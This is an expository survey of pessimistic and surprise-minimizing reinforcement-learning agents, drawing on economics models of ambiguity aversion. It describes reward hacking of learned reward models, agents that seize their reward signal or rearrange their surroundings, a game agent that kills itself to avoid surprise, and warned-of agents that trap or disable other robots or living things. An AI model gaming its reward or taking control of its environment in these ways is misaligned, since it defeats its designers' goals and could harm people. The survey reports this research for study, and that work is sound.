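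The distribution of pessimism may matter more than its amount. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, studied a simulated robot arm that trained with its shoulder in four positions around a circle and then had to work from other positions. They proved that, in an idealized version of such problems, even extreme pessimism does no harm if it is applied equally to rotated copies of the same situation. Milder pessimism can do worse if it is uneven, which can easily happen when the dataset covers some directions better than others.

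### Pessimism about learned rewards

Developers often train language models with estimated rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. It may find answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. This is the lucky-sample problem again, because searching for the highest score also favors answers that the reward model overrates.

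Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and a reward model scored them to pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers but fell to 71.5% with 512. The researchers trained another network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. A large prediction error meant an answer was unusual. Subtracting this error from the score raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%. Other researchers have used the same kind of error as a bonus to reward agents for finding something new.

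Familiarity alone was sometimes a better guide than the reward model. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, the reward model's choice from 512 answers was right 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, and picking the most typical answer without using the reward model raised it to 22.1%. The reward model was evidently of little use on these tasks, so the result is better evidence of when to distrust a reward model than of the general merits of familiar answers.

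Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, connect these penalties directly to economic models of ambiguity aversion. If p is the agent's probability distribution for the reward r, their pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = \min_{Q}\big\{E_Q[r] + \beta R(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is Hansen and Sargent's formula for multiplier preferences, with β in place of θ. It also gives the same values as the smooth ambiguity model with an exponential φ and α equal to 1/β. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). For options A and B, with variances of 0.01 and 0.25, the agent prefers A if β is below 0.6 and B if β is above 0.6.

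Such a penalty helps only if the agent is uncertain in the cases where it is wrong. Developers often measure uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores, but Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that these models can share faults. If all of them overrate flattering answers, their scores will be similar and the penalty will be small.

Pessimism about rewards doesn't always keep an agent close to its data. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to give low scores to the answers it would otherwise score highest, while still matching people's recorded preferences. In a summarization test, using this reward model to pick answers raised the share that beat a human-written summary from 32.0% to 39.2%. A language model trained on its scores performed well even though its answers differed greatly from those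 in the dataset. It didn't need the separate penalty that developers usually add to prevent such differences.

### An agent that asks a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that can ask a mentor for help. The mentor, either a human or a program known to be safe, sometimes chooses actions for the agent. The design is theoretical and assumes unlimited computing power.

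The agent assigns a probability to each of a very large set of world models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes just enough of the most probable models for their combined probability to exceed β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with a β of 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar action is worth 0.5 under all of them. A new action is worth 0.9 under the first, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third. An 80% pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, so it values the new action at 0.8 and prefers it. A 95% pessimistic agent considers all three, so it values the new action at 0 and prefers the familiar one.

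Before acting, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose the action. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were right. The mentor takes over if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

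In the example, suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the new action, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything up to 2. The 95% pessimistic agent then asks the mentor roughly 17% of the time, and the 80% pessimistic agent 3%. If the mentor takes the new action and it pays off, the agent can rule out the third model and take the action itself next time. Pessimism therefore leads this agent to ask instead of experimenting, but only because Cohen and Hutter gave it a separate rule for asking. Without a mentor, the 95% pessimistic agent would repeat the familiar action.

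Cohen and Hutter proved that if the true world model is among those the agent considers, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads earns twice as much reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

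Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause an event that has never happened. For any such event E, imagine a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can favour the real world over this model until E happens, so a pessimistic enough agent keeps considering it. Under this model, causing E is worth nothing, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If the model's initial probability is w, the probability that the agent never causes E first is at least

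$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

The designers don't need to describe E or know that it is bad, although the agent's models must be complex enough to detect it. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because the evidence gathered raises the probability of models that fit the real world.

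The guarantee covers good events too, so an agent this cautious won't be the first to try a useful new treatment. If its mentor causes an accident, that accident no longer counts as unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter also suggest, without proving it, that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward signal. The agent might be unsure whether its reward is the number its operators type in or their satisfaction. A Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out, while a pessimistic one would assume the worst case, in which satisfaction is what counts and taking over brings little reward.

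### When a pessimistic agent can keep learning

Many agents now continue to learn after offline training. If they remain pessimistic, the simplest prediction is that they will stay close to the states and actions in their data. Suppose the agent in the earlier example chooses A another 100 times and A's average remains 0.6. A's score rises from 0.50 to 0.53 because its penalty shrinks, while B's stays at 0.3. The agent's preference for A grows as it keeps choosing A, much as ambiguity-averse agents in bandit problems can get stuck with the option they know.

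The penalized agents in Ni and Derman's bandit never left the familiar arm, even with 100 rounds to learn. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents that trained offline with different amounts of pessimism and then kept learning in a simulation. The most pessimistic agent did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic agent did best when the researchers changed the rewards and the way the environment worked. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

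Allowing an agent to explore later may not undo its earlier caution. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent explores slowly if offline training has left it with almost no chance of trying unfamiliar actions. Further training can even narrow its behaviour. If an agent will keep learning, they recommend that it retain some chance of trying actions the data doesn't cover.

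A pessimistic agent might instead gather more data. In theory, a maxmin agent that plans ahead will do this if it has enough time to use what it learns, as in the four-period bandit. A fixed penalty removes this incentive because it applies to every visit to an unfamiliar state, regardless of how much the visit would reduce later uncertainty. In practice, designers usually give the agent a separate reason to explore. The system in the 2026 comparison keeps several policies with different amounts of pessimism and chooses among them using a bonus for those it has tried less in similar situations.

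The agent might also make its surroundings resemble its data. Suppose it will spend ten steps in an unfamiliar room, where it expects a reward of 0.8 per step minus a penalty of 0.5. If it rearranged the room to look like those in its dataset, it would expect 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.1. Rearranging the room raises its score by 0.2 per step, so it would give up to 2 units of reward to do it. An agent without the penalty would leave the room alone, because it expects more reward from the room as it is.

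This works only if the agent already has data on rearranging rooms, since otherwise the penalty applies to the rearranging too. Cohen and Hutter proved that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event does not help their agent earn reward as the agent values it. Pessimism could therefore lead an agent to restore familiar conditions by familiar means, but it discourages new kinds of intervention.

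No agent in these experiments is reported to have changed its surroundings to match its data. In most of the experiments, the agent had little opportunity to do so because it controlled a simulated robot's body or chose among written answers.

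## Minimizing surprise and seeking novelty

Pessimistic agents earn reward for a task and lose some of it in unfamiliar states. Researchers train other agents without a task, using only intrinsic motivation, a reward based on properties of the agent's own experience. Such an agent can be rewarded for curiosity, which means finding what it can't yet predict, or for minimizing surprise by staying with what it can. Some agents trained to minimize surprise take control of their surroundings.

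Surprise here is a technical term for the negative natural logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's model. An event with a one in two chance has a surprise of 0.69, and an event with a one in 100 chance has a surprise of 4.61. The average surprise of a random process is its entropy.

### Surprise, noise and ignorance

Suppose an agent can draw balls, with replacement, from urn A, which is half red, or from another urn that is either 20% or 80% red. The agent thinks the two percentages are equally likely. The chance of red on the first draw is one half for both urns, so they have the same expected surprise, 0.69.

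In urn A, all of this surprise is noise that learning cannot reduce. In the other urn, an agent that knew the contents would still face an average surprise of 0.50 per draw. The remaining 0.19 comes from ignorance of the urn's contents and disappears as the agent sees more draws.

For a single draw, an agent that minimizes surprise is indifferent between the urns. For a long series of draws it prefers the unknown urn, because an urn with an uneven mix is easier to predict once the agent has learned which color is more common. A curious agent that is rewarded for learning also prefers the unknown urn, but loses interest once it knows the contents. An ambiguity-averse agent that has to bet on one draw prefers urn A, the known urn.

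Surprise minimization differs from ambiguity aversion, although both sound like a dislike of uncertainty. An ambiguity-averse agent has no objection to a fair coin toss, because the odds are known, but a surprise minimizer dislikes the toss even when it knows the odds, because it still can't predict the outcome.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will see next and earns more reward when the prediction is worse. As a place becomes familiar, the predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so the agent moves on. A popular version, random network distillation, trains one network to predict the output of a second network whose weights are random and fixed, so a large error marks something unfamiliar.

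This method fails on noise, because an agent can never learn to predict it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the example of an agent that gets stuck watching static on a television, and researchers now call this the noisy-television problem.

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, calculated how strongly noise attracts an agent that tries to make its observations as varied as possible. If the agent can divide its time freely, the time it spends in each state is proportional to e^h, where h is the entropy of what it might see there. Suppose three rooms each have a different, unchanging view, and a fourth has a television that shows one of 20 pictures at random. There are 23 possible sights, and the agent tries to see each equally often, so it spends 20/23 of its time, or 87%, in front of the television.

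The usual remedy is to reward the agent for learning instead. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Every roll of a fair die is surprising in the ordinary technical sense, but someone who already knows the die is fair learns nothing from it. In the urn example, the first draw from the unknown urn has a Bayesian surprise of 0.19, compared with zero for urn A.

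In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) built an agent whose model summarizes each coming state in a hidden variable. The agent's reward is the difference between its beliefs about that variable before and after it sees the state. They divided the possible states of a simulated running robot into 100 regions. Their agent reached about 73 of them, compared with 60 for an agent rewarded for prediction error, 26 for random network distillation and 17 for random actions. They also tested the agent on tasks with random events, including one resembling a noisy television, and the results suggest that it handled noise well.

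### An agent that prefers the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the reward. Their agent keeps a model p of the states it has visited since the current episode began. At each step it acts, sees a new state s, and receives

$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

which is the negative of its surprise. It then adds the new state to its records, refits the model and acts again.

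In a small version of Tetris, with a 4-by-10 board and three-square pieces, the model records how often each square has been filled. A square that has been filled in 5% of the states so far contributes −0.05 to the reward if it is empty and −3.00 if it is filled. The total reward is highest when the board looks the way it usually does.

The agent's policy also takes the model as an input, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change what counts as familiar. This can make it worthwhile to accept surprise now to reduce it later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. Suppose surprise is 1.4 per step outside, 3 for each of the five unfamiliar steps needed to build the shelter, and 0.2 per step indoors. Building adds 8 more surprise than standing outside for five steps, and each step indoors then avoids 1.2, so total surprise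 is lower with the shelter after seven steps indoors.

An agent that minimizes surprise can do nothing if its environment doesn't change by itself. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose unstable environments, which become more disordered unless the agent acts. In Tetris, random play produced states with an estimated entropy of 17.1. An agent trained to seek novelty raised this only to 18.6, while the surprise minimizer lowered it to 5.2.

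The surprise minimizer was not given a score, but after 3,000 rounds of training it had stopped losing at Tetris and played as well as an agent trained on the game's reward. In the shooting game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw boxes at it. The novelty-seeking agents got worse at Tetris and Doom as training went on, and they made the robot jump off the cliff.

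Minimizing surprise did not always work on its own. In the Atari game River Raid, the surprise-minimizing agent reached slightly more disordered states than random play did. It didn't learn to walk well on a treadmill until the researchers added a bonus for novelty. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it needed a similar bonus to discover a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. With the bonus, it searched for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later.

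The agent also found that it could avoid surprise more easily by ending the game. In Doom it tried to die as soon as possible, because dying returned it to the familiar starting position. In Tetris it stacked pieces in a single tower to end the game. To prevent this, Berseth and colleagues had to make the Doom player invincible during training and let each Tetris episode continue after a loss. The skilful play therefore came from both the reward and these changes to the rules.

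Designers can also give the agent a goal by choosing what it finds familiar. When Berseth and colleagues started the agent's records with pictures of a checkerboard pattern, it arranged its Tetris pieces to imitate the pattern. They also suggest that surprise minimization might discourage an agent from exploiting a badly written reward, if that would require unusual behaviour.

### The dark room, and objects out of sight

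Most of these agents could see everything that mattered, but an agent with a limited view can avoid surprise by looking away. Critics of surprise minimization call this the dark-room problem, because the most predictable place is an empty, unlit room, and an agent that minimizes surprise should find one and stay there.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to solve the problem by giving the agent an objective that includes what it can't see. Their agent has a model of hidden parts of the world, such as the position of an object that has moved out of view. In their example, a goat wanders off while the agent is chopping down a tree. An agent that only tries to make its next observation predictable can ignore the goat. An agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty about hidden parts of the world has a reason to find the goat, and if it also tries to keep its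 beliefs stable, it has a reason to build a fence.

The difference between finding and fencing is clearer in a formula. Let q_t be the agent's belief at step t, and let q̄ be the average of its beliefs over T steps. Then

$$H(\bar q) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(q_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t R(q_t \,\|\, \bar q)$$

where H is entropy and R is relative entropy, as in Hansen and Sargent's model. The left side is the quantity that Rhinehart and colleagues set out to minimize. On the right, one term measures how unsure the agent is at a typical moment, and the other measures how much its beliefs move around.

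Suppose a particle bounces at random among four cells. An agent that never looks has an uncertainty of 1.39 nats, and its beliefs don't change. An agent that watches constantly always knows where the particle is, but its beliefs keep changing, by 1.39 nats as well. The sum of uncertainty and belief change is therefore the same for both. An agent can reduce the sum only by stopping the particle and remembering where it is, which brings both quantities close to zero.

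Rhinehart and colleagues tested several rewards based on these quantities. Their main reward, IC2, penalizes only changes in the agent's beliefs. In principle, an agent could score perfectly by staying equally ignorant forever, but the trained agents didn't do this. The researchers think leaving out the penalty for uncertainty made the agents more likely to explore.

One test had an empty room and a busy room with moving particles, which the agent could stop permanently by tagging them. The larger version had five particles, and the agent saw a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 grid. The earlier surprise-minimizing agent, applied to what it could see, often hid in the empty room. An agent rewarded for information about the hidden state found the particles and watched them without stopping them, while the IC2 agent found and stopped them.

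The same differences appeared in two three-dimensional games. In Doom, the IC2 agent turned in a circle and shot the monsters it found, while the information seeker kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view. The monster was in effect a noisy television. Even after an agent has learned all the rules of the world, it can keep gaining information about the current state of the world as long as things move unpredictably.

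In the other game, the IC2 agent froze a bouncing box. An agent rewarded for both stability and information trapped the box against a wall and let it keep bouncing, probably because it could still learn from a moving box. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each method only three times, but the pattern was similar across the environments.

The agent can't control objects that it doesn't know exist. The researchers therefore trained a separate policy to explore, rewarding it for finding situations that the model predicted badly, and used the experience it gathered to train the model on moving objects.

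Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots given the same reward in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other, since a disabled robot is easier to predict. They also warn that an agent might trap or destroy living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to reduce future uncertainty more. They didn't test either case, but stopping particles and shooting monsters are simple examples of the same behaviour.

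Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an agent that controls its environment because it dislikes uncertainty. But the uncertainty isn't ambiguity, because the agent has a single set of probabilities for where each object might be. It would stop a particle even if it understood the particle's random movements perfectly. An ambiguity-averse agent would have no reason to do that unless the particle affected its payoffs.

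### Combining the two drives

People seem to want both novelty and familiarity. According to Wu's *Computational Curiosity* (2015), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne thought people explore most at a middle level of stimulation, because too little bores them and too much drives them away. Designers of artificial agents have combined the two drives in other ways.

In Fickinger and colleagues' adversarial surprise method, two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy's reward is the total log-probability of what it observes during its turn, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of that total, which favors leaving the agent where Control can't easily get back to a predictable state.

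This arrangement protects the explorer from the noisy television. If Control can always reach a quiet place before its turn ends, the explorer gains nothing from leaving the agent in front of random pictures. The explorer can make the outcome more varied only by starting Control in different parts of the environment, so that Control ends up in different quiet places. Fickinger and colleagues proved that if such a place is always exactly T steps away, the agent will visit somewhere within T steps of every state.

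They tested the method in a grid of four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights. Over training, the agent visited all four. Random network distillation got distracted by the lights, and the surprise minimizer stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. As the two policies competed, Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to go back to the lights, and Control then learned to pick up a key and lock the door between the rooms. Instead of only hiding, Control changed its surroundings so that Explore couldn't expose it to surprise.

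Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, point out that competitive training of this kind can be unstable. Their agent instead chooses before each episode whether to minimize or maximize surprise, and treats the choice as a two-armed bandit. Its feedback is

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

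where H is the entropy of the states it visited and H_rand is the entropy under random actions. The reasoning is that an agent whose experience differs greatly from the results of random actions must be controlling something. With the entropies that Berseth and colleagues measured in Tetris, minimizing surprise would score 0.70 and seeking novelty 0.09, so the agent would minimize.

The adaptive agent chose to minimize surprise in Tetris and to maximize it in a quiet maze. It found the maze's exit, while an agent that could only minimize surprise stood still. In the Atari game Freeway, the agent that could only minimize surprise scored nothing, and the adaptive agent did slightly better than one that could only maximize surprise.

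The feedback measures how much the agent changes its experience, which may have little to do with what its designers want. Hugessen and colleagues also built a game that awards points for catching butterflies, which move at random. The agent never sees the points. On a large map, random actions catch few butterflies, so catching them changes the entropy most, and the adaptive agent caught more than half. On a small map, random actions catch most of them, so avoiding them changed the entropy at least as much as catching them, and the agent learned to avoid them. In games such as Space Invaders, the score had little connection with either raising or lowering entropy.

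This feedback is related to empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, but the feedback includes only the influence the agent has actually used.

### Can a surprise minimizer leave the dark room?

The dark-room problem began as an objection to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of the brain. According to this principle, living things survive by keeping their long-run surprise low. They do this by reducing free energy, a quantity that is never less than surprise and is easier to calculate. An organism can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs to fit the world or by acting to make the world fit its beliefs. Friston and others call this account of behaviour active inference.

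Animals don't usually look for a dark corner and stay there, which seems to contradict the idea that they act to minimize surprise. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston answers that surprise depends on the organism's model of the world. Evolution has given people a model in which they are fed, warm and surrounded by things to see, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. Some cave animals have a different model and do live in the dark.

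Thornton, the information theorist, argues that if an agent's probabilities are just the frequencies of its past sensations, it should shut out the world. But if its model can contain any expectations at all, then every behaviour minimizes surprise under some model, and the theory is true by definition. Clark, the philosopher, thinks the principle reveals a real unity among living things but worries that it fits too many ways of life to explain any one in detail.

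The agents in this section support the first half of Thornton's dilemma. A SMiRL agent usually starts each episode with no fixed expectations, so a dark room becomes familiar once the agent has spent some time there. Friston's answer works only if something other than recent experience determines part of the agent's model, as in the checkerboard experiment, where the researchers supplied the expectations.

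In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, Lundh (2026) discusses a recent restatement of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Lundh repeats Friston's answer and adds that a person who enters a dark room will turn on the light, because doing so resolves uncertainty about what is in it.

Other defenders have said that agents leave dark rooms out of optimism about what they will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this reply, because an agent suited to the dark would be just as optimistic when looking for a dark room.

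### Expected free energy

Turning on the light is a choice about the future, and active inference evaluates such choices by their expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a plan π as approximately

$$G(\pi) = -E\big[\log \tilde p(o)\big] - E\big[R\big(q(x \mid o)\,\|\,q(x \mid \pi)\big)\big]$$

Here o is what the agent will observe and x is the hidden state of the world. The distribution p̃ represents the agent's goals by giving high probability to the observations it prefers. The first term is low when the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second term subtracts the expected change in the agent's beliefs, which is again Bayesian surprise. The agent picks plans with a low G.

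Suppose an agent in a dark room knows the room is equally likely to contain a chair or a table. Its preferences assign probability 0.1 to seeing darkness and 0.45 to seeing each piece of furniture. Staying in the dark has a G of −log 0.1 = 2.30. If the agent turns on the light, the goal term is −log 0.45 = 0.80, and subtracting the information gain of 0.69 leaves a G of 0.11. The agent turns on the light because that action has the lower G.

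If the preferences instead give 0.9 to darkness and 0.05 to each piece of furniture, G is 0.11 for staying in the dark and 2.30 for the light. This agent stays where it is despite the information it could gain.

An agent that likes all three sights equally also turns on the light, because the goal terms cancel and only the information term is left. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes the general property that expected free energy reduces to information gain when an agent has no preferences. Once this agent knows what is in the room, though, light and darkness are equally good to it. Curiosity can lead an agent to explore a dark room, but whether it is content to stay there afterward depends on its preferences.

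An earlier formula, in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013), used a different exploratory term, valuing a plan by its expected utility plus the entropy of its outcomes. This explains why people want more variety in chocolate bars, which differ little in utility, than in cars. But entropy rewards random variety as much as informative variety, so an agent with no strong preferences would have the noisy-television problem to some extent.

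### Where the information term comes from

Expected free energy gives an agent a reason to leave a dark room, but it would answer the objection better if it followed from minimizing surprise. Friston and others have argued that it does follow, since an agent that minimizes free energy now should also minimize the free energy it expects in the future.

Millidge and colleagues dispute this. They derive what they consider the natural extension of free energy into the future and find that it discourages exploration. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) compares this extension with expected free energy. The information term has a plus sign in the extension, so an agent that minimizes the total avoids observations that would change its beliefs. The same term has a minus sign in expected free energy. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical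 Models* (2021) likewise describes expected free energy as a quantity that was built specifically to produce information seeking and doesn't have the general form of a free energy.

Work from 2025 connects the two quantities but doesn't remove the difficulty. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that an agent can minimize the expected free energy of its plans, plus a term for the complexity of its beliefs, by minimizing an ordinary free energy. This requires adding a prior for the agent's preferences to its model, along with "epistemic priors" that favour informative plans. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) turns the theorem into a practical algorithm. One of the epistemic priors in its version makes a plan more probable the more uncertain the agent is about the states the plan would lead to.

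The theorem simplifies active inference because one calculation now covers both perception and planning, but the designer still adds the curiosity. Active inference therefore answers the dark-room objection by giving the agent goals and a wish to learn, without showing that an agent that only minimizes surprise would acquire either.

The terms of active inference can also mislead readers from economics, where "ambiguity" means ignorance about probabilities. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that expected free energy can also be written as the sum of "ambiguity" and "risk", both of which the agent tries to keep low. Ambiguity here is the noise that remains in the agent's observations even when it knows the hidden state, and risk is the gap between what it expects to observe and what it prefers to observe.

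An agent that minimizes expected free energy can make the opposite choice to Ellsberg's subjects. Suppose it can bet on drawing red from urn A or from the urn that is either 20% or 80% red, and the hidden state is the urn's contents. The chance of winning is one half for both urns, so the goal terms are equal. But a draw from the unknown urn also provides 0.19 nats of information, while a draw from urn A provides none, so the agent bets on the unknown urn.

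## Controlling the environment instead of learning about it

An agent that dislikes unknown odds can sometimes change them instead of finding out what they are. A shopkeeper who doesn't know how likely a burglary is could study the crime figures, or fit a steel door that makes a burglary unlikely whatever the figures show. Ambiguity aversion makes the door more attractive if the door narrows the range of possible odds, but less attractive if nobody knows how well such doors work.

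### What a safety measure is worth

Economists use the term self-protection for spending that makes a loss less likely, such as buying a burglar alarm. They use self-insurance for spending that makes a loss smaller, such as installing a sprinkler system, which limits the damage from a fire but doesn't prevent one. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on both.

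Suppose an agent might lose 100, with a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and utility equals money. A Bayesian who gives equal weight to the two ends of the range expects to lose 30, while the maxmin agent plans for a probability of 0.5 and an expected loss of 50. The table shows the most each agent would pay for each of five measures.

| Measure | Bayesian | Maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
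| Lowers the chance by 0.1, whatever it is | 10 | 10 |
| Lowers the chance by a third, whatever it is | 10 | 16.7 |
| Caps the chance at 0.2 | 15 | 30 |
| Untested: lowers the chance by two thirds or not at all | 10 | 0 |
| Halves the loss | 15 | 25 |

A cut of 0.1 throughout lowers the worst case and the average by the same amount, so both agents would pay 10 for it. The cap lowers the worst case by 0.3 but the average by only 0.15. The untested measure lowers the Bayesian's average chance of 0.3 by either 0 or 0.2. If those outcomes are equally likely, the measure is as good on average as a certain cut of 0.1. But the maxmin agent won't pay for it, because it does nothing in the worst case.

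Control can also replace learning. Suppose the cap costs 25, and the agent could first pay to find out whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.5. The uninformed Bayesian won't buy the cap, which is worth only 15 to it. If it learned that the chance was 0.5, it would buy the cap and gain 5, so it will pay up to 2.5 for the information. The maxmin agent buys the cap immediately and would pay nothing to learn the chance, because in its worst case it would buy the cap anyway.

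### Two answers on self-protection

Theorists have disagreed about whether ambiguity aversion increases self-protection. Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that it does. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found that it reduces self-protection under fairly ordinary conditions. Both papers use the smooth model and show that ambiguity aversion increases self-insurance when the only two possible outcomes are loss and no loss.

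Snow and Alary et al. disagree because they model different kinds of protective effort. In Snow's model, effort lowers every possible chance of a loss by the same proportion, which narrows the range of possible chances. In Alary et al.'s main case, effort lowers each possible chance by the same amount, so the width of the range stays the same.

In the table, a cut of 0.1 throughout is worth the same to both agents. Alary and colleagues find a negative effect because their agent is also risk-averse. They show that ambiguity aversion works like pessimism, in that the agent acts as if the chance of a loss were some p̂ above its average estimate. For an agent with wealth w that might lose L, the price of a small cut in the chance, per unit of probability, is

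$$\frac{u(w) - u(w-L)}{\hat p\,u'(w-L) + (1-\hat p)\,u'(w)}$$

The numerator is the utility the agent saves by avoiding the loss, which doesn't depend on p̂. The denominator is how much the agent minds paying, where u′ is the utility of a little extra money. The measure might fail, leaving the agent with both the loss and the cost of the measure. Money matters more to the agent when it is poorer, and a pessimistic agent puts a higher probability on ending up poorer, so it minds the payment more.

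Suppose the agent has 200, might lose 100 and has logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion. To cut the chance of loss by one percentage point, it would pay 1.07 if p̂ is 0.3 but only 0.92 if p̂ is 0.5. If the measure instead removes one thirtieth of the chance, as in Snow's model, the cut is still one percentage point at 0.3 but 1.67 points at 0.5. The agent would then pay 1.07 at 0.3 and 1.54 at 0.5, because the extra benefit in the worst case outweighs its greater reluctance to pay.

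Alary and colleagues also show that ambiguity aversion lowers self-protection when effort widens the range of possible chances. In the abstract of the published version, Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) are more cautious than in the earlier one, stating only that it "may decrease" self-protection.

An agent's reluctance to take preventive measures depends on when the agent must make the effort. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) considers measures that people take long before the danger arrives, such as exercising in youth to prevent a heart attack in old age. Pessimism about old age doesn't make the effort more painful in youth. If the measure lowers every possible probability of harm equally, a maxmin agent and an ambiguity-neutral one therefore choose the same amount of it. Agents whose ambiguity aversion weakens as their prospects improve choose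 more. If the measure also narrows the range of possible probabilities, ambiguity aversion raises effort except in some agents whose aversion grows as their prospects improve.

Self-insurance is simpler, because shrinking a loss always makes its unknown probability matter less. But ambiguity aversion can make the best insurance policy an odd one that leaves the agent better off after a larger loss than after a smaller one. In one of Alary and colleagues' examples, an agent might lose 1 or 2, and the ambiguity mainly concerns the larger loss. The best policy pays 0.407 for the smaller loss and 1.630 for the larger one, which leaves the agent 0.593 short after the smaller loss and only 0.370 short after the larger one.

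### When control might not work

Berger finds it implausible that effort would increase ambiguity, which seems reasonable for familiar precautions like exercise, but less so for new ones. Li and Peter (2018), in *Should We Do More When We Know Less?*, argue that people rarely know exactly how well a precaution will work. A sprinkler may fail, and the value of securing a house depends on what happens to the neighbourhood.

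Li and Peter show that when agents don't dislike ambiguity, uncertainty about a measure's effect doesn't change what they would pay for self-protection, provided the average effect stays the same. Their expected utility depends only on the average chance of a loss, which is why the Bayesian in the table would pay 10 for the untested measure. If these agents are risk-averse, the same uncertainty lowers what they would pay for self-insurance, because it makes the size of the remaining loss uncertain.

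An ambiguity-averse agent also has to worry that a protective measure may itself have unknown odds of working. *Do You Trust Your Insurer?*, an article in the Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization, considers insurance customers who don't know how likely their insurer is to pay a claim. Ambiguity aversion leads them to buy less insurance, although it raises demand when payment is certain. An agent that wants control may therefore first have to learn how reliable the measure is by testing it, instead of studying the danger.

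Experiments have given this theory little support. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (1996), in *An Experimental investigation of the impact of ambiguity*, found only weak evidence that ambiguity affects how people value self-insurance and self-protection. In 2021, Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt studied demand for insurance that might not pay out, which has the same mathematical structure as self-protection. More risk-averse people bought more of it, but ambiguity aversion made no difference.

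### Holding a chaotic system still

Control can also make an environment easier to predict. Hübler and Pines (1993), in *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, simulated agents whose only aim was to predict their surroundings accurately. The state of the environment was a number y between 0 and 1 that changed at each step according to a rule called the logistic map, with some added noise:

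$$y_{n+1} = p\,y_n(1-y_n)$$

When p is above about 3.57, the sequence is usually chaotic, so small differences grow quickly. At p = 4 they double at each step on average, so an error of 0.0001 in measuring the state becomes an error of about 0.1 in predicting it ten steps later. Better measurement helps only a little, since halving the error extends accurate prediction by only one step.

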